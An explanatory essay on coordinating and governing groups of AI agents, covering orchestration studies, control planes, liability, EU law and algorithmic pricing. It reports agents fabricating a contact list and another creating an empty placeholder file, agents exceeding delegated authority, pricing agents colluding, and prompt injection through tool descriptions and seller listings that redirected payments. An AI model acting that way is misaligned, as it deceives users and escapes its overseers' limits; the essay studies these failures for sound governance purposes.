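Kim and colleagues suggest that coordination brings little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. This rule correctly predicted whether a group would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set. But debate helped on the office tasks, even though the single agent averaged 62.9% on them. The statistical support is also weaker than it appears from their summary. The term for this effect in their statistical model was no longer reliable when they allowed for having only six sets of tasks.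 A single agent's success rate still predicted how well the same model would do in a group, but that is a different and less surprising finding.

The tests have other limits. The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks per configuration, and the strongest models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. The equal budgets also favour a single agent. They suit someone who wants the best result for a fixed budget, but a user who would pay more for a better or faster answer might still prefer a group.

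### Errors, delay and cost

The same paper gives an easily misread "error amplification" factor of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised groups. It can't mean that these groups failed 17.2 and 4.4 times as often as a single agent, because single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks in the paper's overall comparison. A group that failed 17.2 times as often would have failed on more than 900% of tasks.

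Kim and colleagues estimated these trace-level factors from the text the agents produced during their runs, as a measure of the extra work caused by coordination failures. The measure is hard to interpret because the independent agents have the highest factor, although the researchers recorded no coordination failures among them.

The task-level factor compares actual failure rates:

$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{1 - P_{\text{group}}}{1 - P_{\text{single}}}$$

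where $P$ is the share of tasks that succeed. Kim and colleagues put this factor at about 1.1 to 1.3. The overall success rates they publish imply slightly lower values. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks, which gives $63.0/53.4 \approx 1.18$. Centralised groups failed on 53.7%, which gives about 1.01. An orchestrator therefore made up for the damage done by dividing the work among agents that don't communicate, but on average it didn't beat a single agent.

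An orchestrator did reduce some kinds of error. Agents left out information they had already established in 8.3% of cases under an orchestrator, 11.2% when they debated and 24.1% when they worked independently. The hybrid group, which had both an orchestrator and links between workers, had coordination failures in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for the centralised group. Adding a second route for coordination evidently creates new chances for misunderstanding.

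Both ways of checking added a lot of work. A single agent took about 7 turns of reasoning per task, the decentralised group 26, the centralised group 28 and the hybrid group 44. Doing without a director saved only about two turns per task, because the debate took nearly as much work.

Delay is a problem more specific to groups with a director, since members may have to queue for its decisions. If each worker needs two minutes of an orchestrator's time after every 18 minutes of work, the orchestrator can keep ten workers busy. With twenty workers, each waits an extra 20 minutes per cycle, and the group finishes no more work than ten would. The owner can add orchestrators, but then they have to coordinate with one another.

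### A fixed order with self-chosen roles

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, reports that a group can do better without a director if each member can see what the others have finished. She tested four main ways to coordinate:

- Coordinator: one agent analyses the task and gives each of the others a role. They then work in parallel.
- Sequential: the agents work in a fixed order. Each reads everything the earlier agents have produced, then chooses a role or decides to contribute nothing.
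- Broadcast: all the agents announce what they intend to do, then make their final choices.
- Shared: the agents choose simultaneously, with access only to a record of the roles they took in earlier tasks.

Only the coordinator directs anyone during the run, since the designer sets the sequential group's order beforehand.

In a pilot with eight agents on GPT-4.1-mini, the sequential group scored 0.724 for quality, the coordinator's group 0.640, and the other two about 0.51 each. With 16 agents on each of three stronger models, the sequential group again did better than the coordinator's:

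| Model | Sequential | Coordinator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.875 | 0.767 | +14% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.829 | 0.738 | +12% |
| GLM-5 | 0.800 | 0.713 | +12% |

Dochkina argues that finished work is better information than a plan, a statement of intent or a record of past tasks. The results fit this explanation, but they don't isolate the effect of removing the director. The coordinator's workers ran in parallel and couldn't read one another's finished work, while the sequential agents could. A coordinator that assigned each role after reading the work so far might have done just as well. The broadcast and shared groups also had no director, and they did clearly worse than the coordinator's group.

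The sequential group is also slow. With 16 agents, it needs 16 steps in a row, whereas a group with a coordinator needs two, one to assign the roles and one for all the agents to work at once.

Dochkina also concludes that less capable models need more structure. In a separate test with eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher when agents chose their roles freely (0.594) than when they had fixed ones (0.574). GLM-5 did worse with free choice (0.519 compared with 0.574). But the claim about weaker models is based only on GLM-5, which still did better in the sequential group than under a coordinator. A designer can also write fixed roles before the run, so a model that needs them doesn't necessarily need a director.

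There are other reasons for caution. Dochkina is the sole author, and the tasks were artificial, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. A language model judged the quality of the answers, and Dochkina acknowledges that such judges may prefer longer ones. The 14% advantage is less than two points on the judge's 16-point scale, so a modest bias towards answers that build on one another could explain part of it.

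### From equal peers to planners and workers

Cursor replaced a group of equal coding agents with one that has separate roles, because the equal agents had avoided difficult tasks. In the new system, Lin writes, planner agents explore the code and create tasks, and they can start more planners for particular areas. Each worker takes a task and finishes it without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether to continue.

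Lin's team also tried an integrator, an agent that checked quality and settled conflicts between workers. They removed it because it caused more bottlenecks than it solved, and the workers could already handle conflicts themselves. Cursor therefore ended up with partial orchestration, in which the planners split the work and the judge stops it, but the workers settle their own conflicts.

This was a company's account of its own product, and the team didn't compare the old and new systems in a controlled test. But the account makes sense, because no peer had a reason to take on a hard problem that would hold it up while the others made visible progress, and a planner can assign such a problem to an agent. Carlini's compiler project supports this indirectly, since his agents worked well on separate tests but needed him to find a way to split up the kernel.

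Dochkina's agents didn't have to divide the job beforehand, because each received the whole task and added whatever seemed to be missing. The two results are compatible if a director helps a group when someone must split one large job into parts, and helps much less when the parts already exist or members can build on one another's finished work. The experiments with CooperBench suggest that a director may also help when the parts must be put back together, because teams with one agent in charge of merging did better than pairs without a lead.

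### One place to stop the group, and one place to fail

A director might be worth having for safety even if it doesn't improve the work. Every action could pass through one system that checks it, records it and can halt the whole group.

Kang, Yang and Amin (2025), in *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance*, develop this argument. Their control plane is a layer of software through which all messages between the AI systems must pass. They illustrate it with a network of twelve hospitals, where an AI system recommends changing a patient's dose of blood-thinning medicine:

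1. The control plane checks that the message uses the correct medical codes, and rejects it if it is ambiguous.
2. It compares the recommendation with clinical guidelines and the patient's other medicines.
3. It finds a policy that requires clinicians to review such changes, so it blocks every pharmacy action and sends them the case with the reasons for the recommendation.
4. When they approve, it records who did so and which versions of the model and policy were in use.
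5. It passes the order to the pharmacy system. If that system doesn't respond, it alerts a clinician to place the order by hand.

Without a centre, the designers would have to build the same checks into every system that can send an order to a pharmacy. One hospital with an outdated policy could then let an unsafe order through. Investigators would also have to piece together what happened from many separate records. Kang and colleagues argue plausibly that a centre makes both problems easier to avoid, but their hospital network is hypothetical, and they leave testing to future work.

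The control plane can break down. If it works 99.9% of the time, it is out of action for almost nine hours a year. Its designers must choose whether orders during those hours go through unchecked or are all held back, and in a hospital either choice can harm patients. In San Francisco, some Waymo vehicles were left standing at junctions because the remote team they relied on answered more slowly, even though it never went out of action.

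An attacker who takes over the centre can also do more damage than one who takes over a single member. Suppose each system has a 1% chance of being taken over in a given year, independently of the others. In a group of twenty without a centre, an attacker has an 18% chance of taking over at least one agent, but almost no chance of controlling most of the group. If a centre commands all twenty, there is a 1% chance that an attacker takes it over and controls the whole group at once. Which is worse depends on what one agent can do alone. If any agent can delete the customer database, a centre that blocks such actions removes the more likely danger. If serious harm takes many agents, a centre makes it easier to cause, because the attacker only has to take over one system.

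The assumption of independence favours the group without a centre. If all twenty agents run on the same model, one malicious document might compromise most of them even without an orchestrator. An orchestrator that runs on a language model is also exposed, because it reads what every member sends. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers planted text in an agent's documents or memory and steered its later actions. So an attacker who can influence any one member may be able to influence the orchestrator through that member's reports.

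Having a director doesn't guarantee control over the agents below it either. *MasDrift* (Xu and colleagues, 2026), as summarised by Pan and colleagues, tested whether groups stay within their authority when agents delegate work. In some centralised hierarchies, violations became more common as the chain of delegation grew longer, even when the group completed more of its tasks, so task completion alone would have made the deeper hierarchy look better.

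One likely reason is that restrictions get lost. A limit such as "ask before changing the users table" has to be passed on at every handoff. If an agent violates it, the director may see only a summary that doesn't mention the table.

A check at the point of action avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on agents passing the instruction along intact. The database can refuse any change to the users table that lacks a person's approval, whichever agent asks and whatever its instructions are. Pan and colleagues recommend independent gates like this, which agents cannot waive. They also advise treating an agent's authority like that of "an untrusted service account", a software login that permits only what its job requires. The same restriction makes sense for an orchestrator, since its errors reach every member.

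The safety argument is therefore strongest for centralising some checks and the power to stop the group. Neither requires a system that splits the work, assigns it or decides what members may know. A person could hold a switch that revokes every agent's access to the repository while the agents organise everything else themselves. That switch should not run through an orchestrator, because one that has failed or been taken over could keep the group running.

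## Who answers for a group that no system directs

A person who can revoke every agent's access to a repository has authority over the group, even if the agents organise all the work themselves. An agent can also orchestrate others without having authority over them. A building firm's planning agent might divide up and sequence the work of its subcontractors' agents, but each subcontractor could still withdraw its agent or change the agent's instructions.

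### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues classify groups by authority in their 2026 report. They ask how much common governance binds any two agents that interact, and distinguish three tiers:

- Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent. It can set their objectives and permissions, and it trusts them because it knows where they came from.
- Federated governance: several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, which they agree among themselves or accept from a mediating party. Each governs only its own agents.
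- Open environments: no shared framework binds the owners. They have to distrust and check one another's agents, although some may voluntarily adopt common standards.

The tiers are independent of the degree of orchestration, so the two can combine in nine ways.

| | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full orchestration | A firm's orchestrator directs all its coding agents. | A building firm's agent directs its subcontractors' agents under a contract. | An agent hires unknown agents online and directs everything they do for it. |
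| Partial orchestration | A scheduler assigns tasks, and the firm's coders settle the rest. | A marketplace pairs buyers' agents with sellers' agents, which then negotiate. | An agent awards tasks to unknown bidders, which decide how to do them. |
| Non-orchestration | Carlini's agents claim their own tasks. | Clinics' agents buy from one wholesaler under its terms. | Rival shops' agents react to one another's public prices. |

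In the first column, one owner can change any agent, whether or not an orchestrator directs it. In the last column, even a full orchestrator has no authority over an agent whose owner withdraws it. *Governance by Design* (2026) argues that existing frameworks are broadly adequate for "designed, orchestrated pipelines" but not for groups that emerge across the internet. This contrast combines two differences: whether a system directs the group, and whether one party owns all the agents. An undirected group inside one firm still has an obvious party to answer for it, which an orchestrated group of strangers' agents may lack.

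An organisation can leave the first tier without deciding to. If it builds a customer-service agent to talk to people, and a customer sends an agent instead, the group includes an agent the organisation doesn't govern.

### The responsibility-gap argument

Suppose ten clinics each use their own agent to buy a medicine from a wholesaler that has 600 doses. Each clinic normally orders 50, so there is enough for all. But each agent has instructions to order 150 if the wholesaler's stock falls below 560.

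The first clinic orders its usual 50 doses, which leaves 550. The next three agents see the low stock and order 150 each, which leaves 100. The fifth agent also orders 150 and gets the last 100. The other five clinics get nothing.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm by learning machines whose behaviour their makers can't predict or control. For the clinics, the argument would go as follows:

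1. Each agent stayed within its mandate, and each mandate was reasonable.
2. The harm came from the interaction between the agents.
3. Nobody controlled the interaction.
4. People are responsible only for what they control.
5. Therefore, nobody is responsible for the harm.

The agents stayed within their mandates, but the mandates may not have been reasonable. Ordering extra when supplies run low makes sense for one clinic, but its manager could have foreseen what would happen if other clinics did the same.

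Harm can come from an interaction. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, gives the example of the 2010 Flash Crash, when trading programs reacted to one another after a large sell order and temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value, although no individual program malfunctioned. Nugteren also cites an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) in which two models produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases together, compared with under 3% separately. But that experiment studied adversaries who deliberately combine safe models, and such an adversary would clearly be responsible.

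It is also true that nobody controlled the clinics' agents while they were ordering. The fourth premise is the weakest, because people can be responsible for giving up control or for failing to use it earlier. A driver who falls asleep cannot control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for setting off exhausted.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty in government as the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson proposed asking of each person whether their act or omission caused the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion, though ignorance is a poor excuse if they should have known better. He rejected holding only the most senior official responsible, because that ignores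 what the others did, and blaming the whole organisation, because that lets every individual off.

A common test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without the person's act. By this test, no clinic caused the harm. If any one of the four clinics that placed large orders had ordered only 50 doses, the sixth clinic would have received the remaining 50, and the tenth would still have received nothing.

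The test gives a different result for the wholesaler. If the wholesaler had capped each order at 60 doses, the ten clinics together would have ordered at most 590, and all of them would have had enough. A cap fixed in advance wouldn't have made the wholesaler an orchestrator, so whoever runs the venue can have a duty to prevent harmful interactions without directing the agents.

A company that supplied all ten agents with the same ordering rule would also fail the test, since the shortage wouldn't have happened without that rule. The company could have foreseen the problem more easily than any single clinic, because only the company would know that all the agents would react alike. The clinics would still share responsibility if they knew about the rule and could have changed it. Thompson's approach doesn't treat responsibility as a fixed amount, so blaming the wholesaler or the supplier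 doesn't excuse the clinics.

After the Flash Crash, American regulators required exchanges to pause trading in individual stocks after sharp price movements. They placed this duty on the exchanges without first establishing which trader was to blame.

Reid and colleagues argue that each agent should have an identifiable party that answers for its actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails that limit it. This is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't settle who answers for the group. Each of the ten clinics could answer fully for its own agent and correctly point out that the tenth clinic would have gone without anyway.

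Nobody is to blame for a harmful interaction between agents if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it and nobody ran the place where it happened. But a society can still decide who pays for the harm, for example by requiring everyone who deploys such agents to contribute to an insurance fund.

In other cases, which may be more common, someone may well be responsible but investigators can't determine who. Nugteren cites Zhang and colleagues (2025), who asked AI systems to find the cause of failures in groups of agents. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the logs and were uncertain about 15–30% of cases.

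### Is an undirected group one AI system?

The European Union's AI Act attaches most of its duties to AI systems and to the organisations that provide or use them. It has no separate category for agents, but according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models apply to them. The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary".

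The Act's definitions of provider and deployer matter for groups. *Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, including for its own use. A deployer is a person or body that uses a system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional.

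Suppose an employer uses three agents to fill vacancies. One extracts information from applications, another ranks the candidates, and the third invites the best ones to interviews. They coordinate through a shared folder, without an orchestrator. The Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use. Could the employer argue that the extraction agent is a separate and harmless system?

Nugteren reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 treat components that combine to influence a high-risk decision as a single AI system, expressly including agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose together. As Nugteren describes it, the test depends on the agents' joint purpose, whether or not anything directs them. The three agents would therefore probably count as one system, and the employer would be its deployer. The employer would probably also be the provider, because it put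 the group together for its own use. If a vendor had sold the three agents as a package under its own name, the vendor would be the provider.

In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of single agents. They argue that an agent's legal duties depend on the field it works in, what it does to the outside world and whose rights it affects, rather than on its internal architecture.

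*Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that the distinction between provider and deployer collapses in composite systems. Its example is a deployer that takes someone else's open model, builds an agent around it and connects the agent to a live database. But the definitions can handle this case. The model's maker is the provider of the model, and the deployer is also the provider of the agent it built. The deployer may still struggle to get the information it needs from the model's maker, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents worsen this imbalance of information.

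The objection is stronger for groups that nobody put together. The clinics' agents belong to ten organisations and have no joint purpose, so the draft's test wouldn't make them one system. Under the Act, a system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider intends. A group with no provider has no intended purpose, so it can't be high-risk as a group. Each agent would have its own provider and deployer, but nobody would have duties for the group as a whole.

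The wholesaler might have no role under the Act either. The Act's list of "operators" includes providers, deployers, importers and distributors, but it has no category for someone who only runs a place where other people's agents interact. If private individuals sent agents to buy medicine for themselves, those agents would have no deployer in the Act's sense.

### Which duties apply now

The table shows the main duties as of October 2026. For high-risk systems, it uses the later dates that the EU adopted in July.

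| Duty | When it applies | What it covers in a group |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people | Already | Every agent, whatever its risk class |
| Risk management for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Already | The models that the agents run on |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | Since 2 August 2026 | Agents that deal directly with people |
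| Requirements for high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products | The employer's three agents, but probably not the clinics' agents |

Nugteren points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires model makers to test for collusion and miscoordination. But these tests measure the tendencies of one model, so they can't detect a problem that appears only when different models interact.

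The transparency duty has a similar limit. In Nugteren's account of the draft guidelines from May, if a provider can't reliably tell whether its agent will interact with a person, the agent must disclose that it is artificial wherever such interaction is likely. But the draft doesn't cover several agents behind one interface shaping a single answer. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports that the final guidelines contain specific wording on agents.

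The Act's high-risk requirements come closest to covering interactions between AI systems. Its definition of foreseeable misuse includes misuse that results from such interaction. Providers will also have to analyse these interactions after a system is on the market. Nugteren notes that no provider can test its agent with every system it might interact with, but that it is becoming harder to claim that interactions are unforeseeable.

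If a serious incident involves several providers' systems, each provider reports what it can see in its own logs. Makers of general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities. The reports could all be accurate without any of them explaining how the systems together caused the harm.

### Who pays for the harm

People who are harmed need a way to claim compensation, in addition to rules that providers must follow. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* states that no major jurisdiction had passed legislation that directly addressed liability for autonomous agents by mid-2026. Courts apply existing law by analogy, with inconsistent results. The book advises practitioners to assume that the deployer will be liable unless a contract provides otherwise.

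That default works for the employer with three agents, but not for a harm that involves several deployers. Suppose three firms each had an agent with access to a customer's files, and one of the agents deleted them. The logs don't show which, and each is equally likely to have done it. In a civil case, the customer usually has to prove that a particular defendant is more likely than not to have caused the harm. The probability for each firm is one in three, so the customer could lose against all three, even though one of them caused the loss.

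Courts have sometimes made exceptions. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in another man's direction, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from, so California's Supreme Court put the burden on each hunter to prove that he hadn't caused the injury. Both hunters had been careless, though. It would be much harder to justify treating the three firms the same way if two of them had run their agents with proper care.

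*Acting with AI* (2026), which deals mainly with American law, points out that the developer or deployer most likely to be liable has a conflict of interest, because it also controls the logs that could prove its liability. Chains of delegation between agents will make those logs harder to interpret. Even when a court can identify the responsible party, that party may be unable to pay. The paper suggests that strict liability, compulsory insurance or no-fault funds would suit such cases better.

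Strict liability means an injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the revised EU Product Liability Directive allows courts to treat software, including AI, as a product for no-fault claims. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with it. This could help someone injured by an interaction between agents, but they would still have to show that at least one agent was defective and caused the injury. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as higher rent.

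### One pricing system for competing landlords

In competition law, a central system can change the legal question even when the harm is the same. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, so a court must find an agreement even if tenants pay more because landlords' rents rise together. The landlords' use of a shared pricing system can help establish that agreement.

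RealPage, a Texas company, licenses software that recommends rents for apartments. In its US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the government sets out how it believes the system harmed competition:

1. Competing landlords each signed a contract with RealPage.
2. Two of its products collected private data from the landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy.
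3. The software used this data to recommend rents to their competitors.
4. Built-in rules, called guardrails, tended to push rents above the level that competition would have produced.

The government alleged that the landlords had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive information and to use software that aligned their prices. Each landlord could sign its own contract, so the centre connected them even if they never spoke to one another. (Some also discussed pricing at meetings that RealPage hosted.)

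RealPage was at most a partial orchestrator. It chose what information shaped each rent it recommended, but landlords could reject the recommendation. The government's case didn't depend on RealPage dictating every price.

RealPage settled in November 2025 under a deal that required no damages or admission of wrongdoing (Rico, 2025). A judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to Law360's case-tracking page, *United States of America et al v. RealPage, Inc* (2024). No court therefore decided whether the alleged agreements were unlawful.

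Under the settlement, the software can generally use only public data and the landlord's own private data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may also train the software on competitors' private data if it is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases. Any limits on price changes must treat rises and falls alike, and landlords must set those limits individually. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

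Training the software resembles designing a group, and running it resembles orchestrating one. The settlement largely removes the centre that pooled competitors' data while the software ran, but it leaves a common design. Landlords whose software uses the same trained models may still react alike to the same news, and they can still react to one another's public rents. Critics quoted by Common Dreams called the settlement a sham because "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing".

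The vendor of such a system and the companies that use it may both have to answer for it. MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reports that LivCor, a landlord, agreed to pay $7 million to settle claims by nine states over its use of RealPage.

### When each rival has its own algorithm

Suppose each landlord has its own pricing agent, which reads competitors' public rents every morning. The landlords don't pool private data or share a vendor. Experiments have shown that such agents can keep prices above the competitive level just by adjusting to one another's prices.

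Under US federal law, this adjustment isn't an agreement by itself. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court said that tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices high without agreeing to, is "not in itself unlawful". In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), it ruled that a complaint must do more than show that companies behaved alike. Tenants would need evidence that the landlords had agreed on something, such as installing agents that wouldn't undercut one another.

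California's *Assembly Bill No. 325* (2025), in force since January 2026, addresses some of the situations between these cases. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or while coercing someone to adopt its recommended price. It does not define coercion, so courts will have to decide what counts.

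This definition doesn't require a centre that operates while the algorithm runs. A program might be "common" even if two landlords used separate copies of it and never exchanged private data. Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) points out that the law doesn't expressly exempt public competitor data. If two landlords gave similar instructions to the same language model, a court might have to decide whether they used one method or two.

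| Arrangement | Federal law | California's AB 325 |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor pools landlords' private data and recommends rents | Contracts with the vendor may help to prove an agreement | A common algorithm, unlawful with a conspiracy or coercion |
| Landlords run separate copies of one program on public data | Tenants need other evidence of an agreement | Probably a common algorithm, subject to the same conditions |
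| Each landlord has a different program that reads public rents | Adjustment alone is lawful | Not a common algorithm, though the general ban on conspiracies applies |

AB 325 also makes it easier to begin any of these kinds of cases under California's main competition law. A complaint has to make a conspiracy plausible, but it doesn't have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Cleary Gottlieb notes that it is unclear how much this differs from the federal standard. To win, tenants would still have to prove the conspiracy.

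So landlords with separate algorithms could charge the same high rents as landlords with a common vendor and face no liability. This apparent responsibility gap comes from the law's focus on agreement. There are people to hold responsible, since each landlord chose its agent, gave it instructions and kept the profits.

A long-standing reason for that focus is the lawyer Donald Turner's 1962 argument that courts couldn't sensibly order a company to ignore its competitors' prices when it sets its own. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that competitors have in effect reached an agreement when each keeps its prices high because it expects the others to do the same, and that the law could deter them from doing so.

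Pricing agents weaken Turner's objection, because a court can examine their instructions, test them in a simulated market and order changes. Such an order would be more practical than telling a manager to ignore competitors. Deciding what to prohibit would be hard. An agent that quickly matches a competitor's price cut saves its own customers money, but competitors that expect their cuts to be matched have less reason to make them.

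## Ways to govern a group without directing it

Owners, marketplaces and regulators can govern a whole group of AI systems by limiting what its members do, while leaving the members to direct the group themselves. Similarly, a court that orders a landlord to change its pricing agent governs that agent without directing the rental market.

### When a rule becomes a director

Suppose a test server accepts at most 60 requests a minute from each coding agent. The limit may slow the agents down, but it doesn't settle any of the seven directing decisions. The agents still choose their tasks, the order of the work and when to stop. If a program raises one agent's limit during the run so that this agent's change goes first, the program is ordering the work, and the group has a partial orchestrator.

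A marketplace operator can verify sellers, publish terms and process payments without directing anyone. But a search program that shows a buyer's agent only ten of 300 sellers directs the agent by controlling what it is told. A complete alphabetical list would let the agent choose which sellers to consider. An operator's program also directs if it assigns a seller to each buyer or settles conflicts by ruling on refunds. Most large marketplaces do at least one of these things, so they are partial orchestrators.

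An emergency stop may or may not count as orchestration. If every agent is built to shut down at midnight, the designer made that decision before the run, so the stop is not orchestration. A program that halts the group when losses pass a threshold is a partial orchestrator, though a very narrow one, because it makes the stopping decision itself, based on events during the run. If a person triggers the stop, that person directs the group at that moment, but the group still has no orchestrator, because an orchestrator is a system.

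A monitor that only records what agents do directs nothing. It starts to direct once it can reject a result or withhold a message.

### Identity and traceable delegation

An agent identity is a lasting identifier that links one running agent to a named person or organisation. It lets an investigator find out which of several identical coding agents deleted a file, and on whose behalf. Traceable delegation also records each time one agent passes authority to another.

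A record alone doesn't keep agents within their authority. In an example from Reid and colleagues' 2026 report, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to the $10,000 it meant while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again before every important action, and having each agent pass on only the authority the next one needs for its task.

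A single owner can do all this with the systems that already manage its employees' logins. A group run by several organisations needs a shared identity system. On the open internet, no widely trusted body issues agent identities, and there is no reliable way to tell everyone that an identity is no longer valid. Current systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which works poorly for long-running agents.

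An identity also doesn't show whether an agent behaves well, and one party may hold many identities. On Moltbook, security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of roughly 88 each. An owner with that many agents could give them all good reputations by having them praise one another, which is called a Sybil attack. If every identity can be traced to its owner, a reputation system can count such praise only once.

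### Protocols for messages and permissions

A protocol is a set of rules for the messages that programs exchange. Two are now common among AI agents. Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to one another, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects them to tools and data.

Under A2A, an agent publishes a card describing what it can do, and other agents read the card and send tasks to that agent. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) dates the first stable version, 1.0, to March 2026. Its main addition for governance is a cryptographic signature on the card, which lets other agents verify who issued it but doesn't prove that the agent has the abilities it claims. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, points out that A2A doesn't describe what an agent calls inside its own process. A subcontractor's agent could pass a building firm's data to a third company, and the A2A messages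 would not show it.

The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026. According to its list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), it has no lasting sessions, so every request carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities. According to the maintainers' blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), authorisation now works more like OAuth and OpenID Connect, two established standards for granting limited access and confirming identity. Clients are recommended ("SHOULD") but not required to identify themselves on each request, so a tool can't rely on every agent to do it.

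Anyone can adopt these protocols, but like typed interfaces, they can't ensure that two agents mean the same thing by a field such as "deadline". They also don't make tools safe. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which malicious instructions in MCP tool descriptions were highly effective against agents.

### How the design of a marketplace changes the result

The rules and layout of a venue, such as a marketplace, affect every agent in it, and its operator can change them without access to any agent. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft to study such effects. Assistant agents bought restaurant meals or building work for customers, and service agents sold them for businesses. A central program ran the search, the messages and the payments. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses,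 and the larger one had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

They measured a customer's gain from a purchase as

$$U = V \cdot F - P$$

where $P$ is the price, $V$ is twice the average price of the items the customer wants, and $F$ is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average, in a restaurant with live music, so $V$ is $22. Finding both for $10 gives a gain of $12. The same dish for $9 without music gives a loss of $9.

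When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain. Results were worse when agents had to write their own queries for an ordinary text search. The total gain also fell as the number of results rose from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

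Agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, in 60% to 100% of cases depending on the model and market. Bansal and colleagues report that agents were 10 to 30 times as likely to accept the first offer as later ones, though for GPT-4.1 in the market for building work the ratio was only 4.5 (60% compared with 13% for the third offer). In such a market, a business gains more by answering quickly than by cutting its price.

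A venue could respond by holding all offers until a deadline and delivering them together. The operator could apply this fixed rule without directing the group. Bansal and colleagues didn't test it, but it might well work, because the stronger models showed almost no preference for businesses at the top of a search list.

The experiments included dishonest sellers, whose descriptions contained invented awards, false warnings about competitors or hidden instructions to the buyer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. With GPT-4o and two small open models, hidden instructions often redirected every payment to the dishonest seller. A venue that removes such descriptions therefore protects customers with weaker agents most. The models were from 2025 and didn't learn from earlier purchases, so the size of each effect may have changed since.

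### Written rules and enforced rules

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether a venue has to enforce its rules. In their simulated market, two firms decide how much of several products to make, and a product's price falls as the firms make more of it. The firms can collude by dividing the products between them. The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs in each, using six pairings of language models:

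- no rules against collusion
- a written prohibition in each agent's prompt
- a public list of violations, penalties and ways to regain good standing, which a program enforces

In the third condition, the program checks public market results for evidence of collusion, applies only the penalties on the list, and logs each one. It never changes a firm's output, so the firms still make their own decisions but have to expect a penalty for collusion.

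Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules and 5.6% of runs with enforcement. The average score on the researchers' collusion scale fell from 3.1 to 1.8. The written prohibition did not reliably reduce collusion. In the Relic experiment, coding agents also did better when software enforced their rules than when they only read them.

The researchers tested their own system in a market with only two firms. The penalties and the measure of collusion both depend on market results, so the firms may have learned to avoid the patterns that bring penalties without competing harder in other ways. Even so, a marketplace that only adds "do not collude" to its terms shouldn't expect that rule to have much effect.

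### Monitoring the population

Some problems are hard to see in the records of any one agent. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

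A monitor reading only one agent's log would have found that agent looking for a file that other agents also mentioned. A record of who created each shared file, and from what source, would have exposed the mistake.

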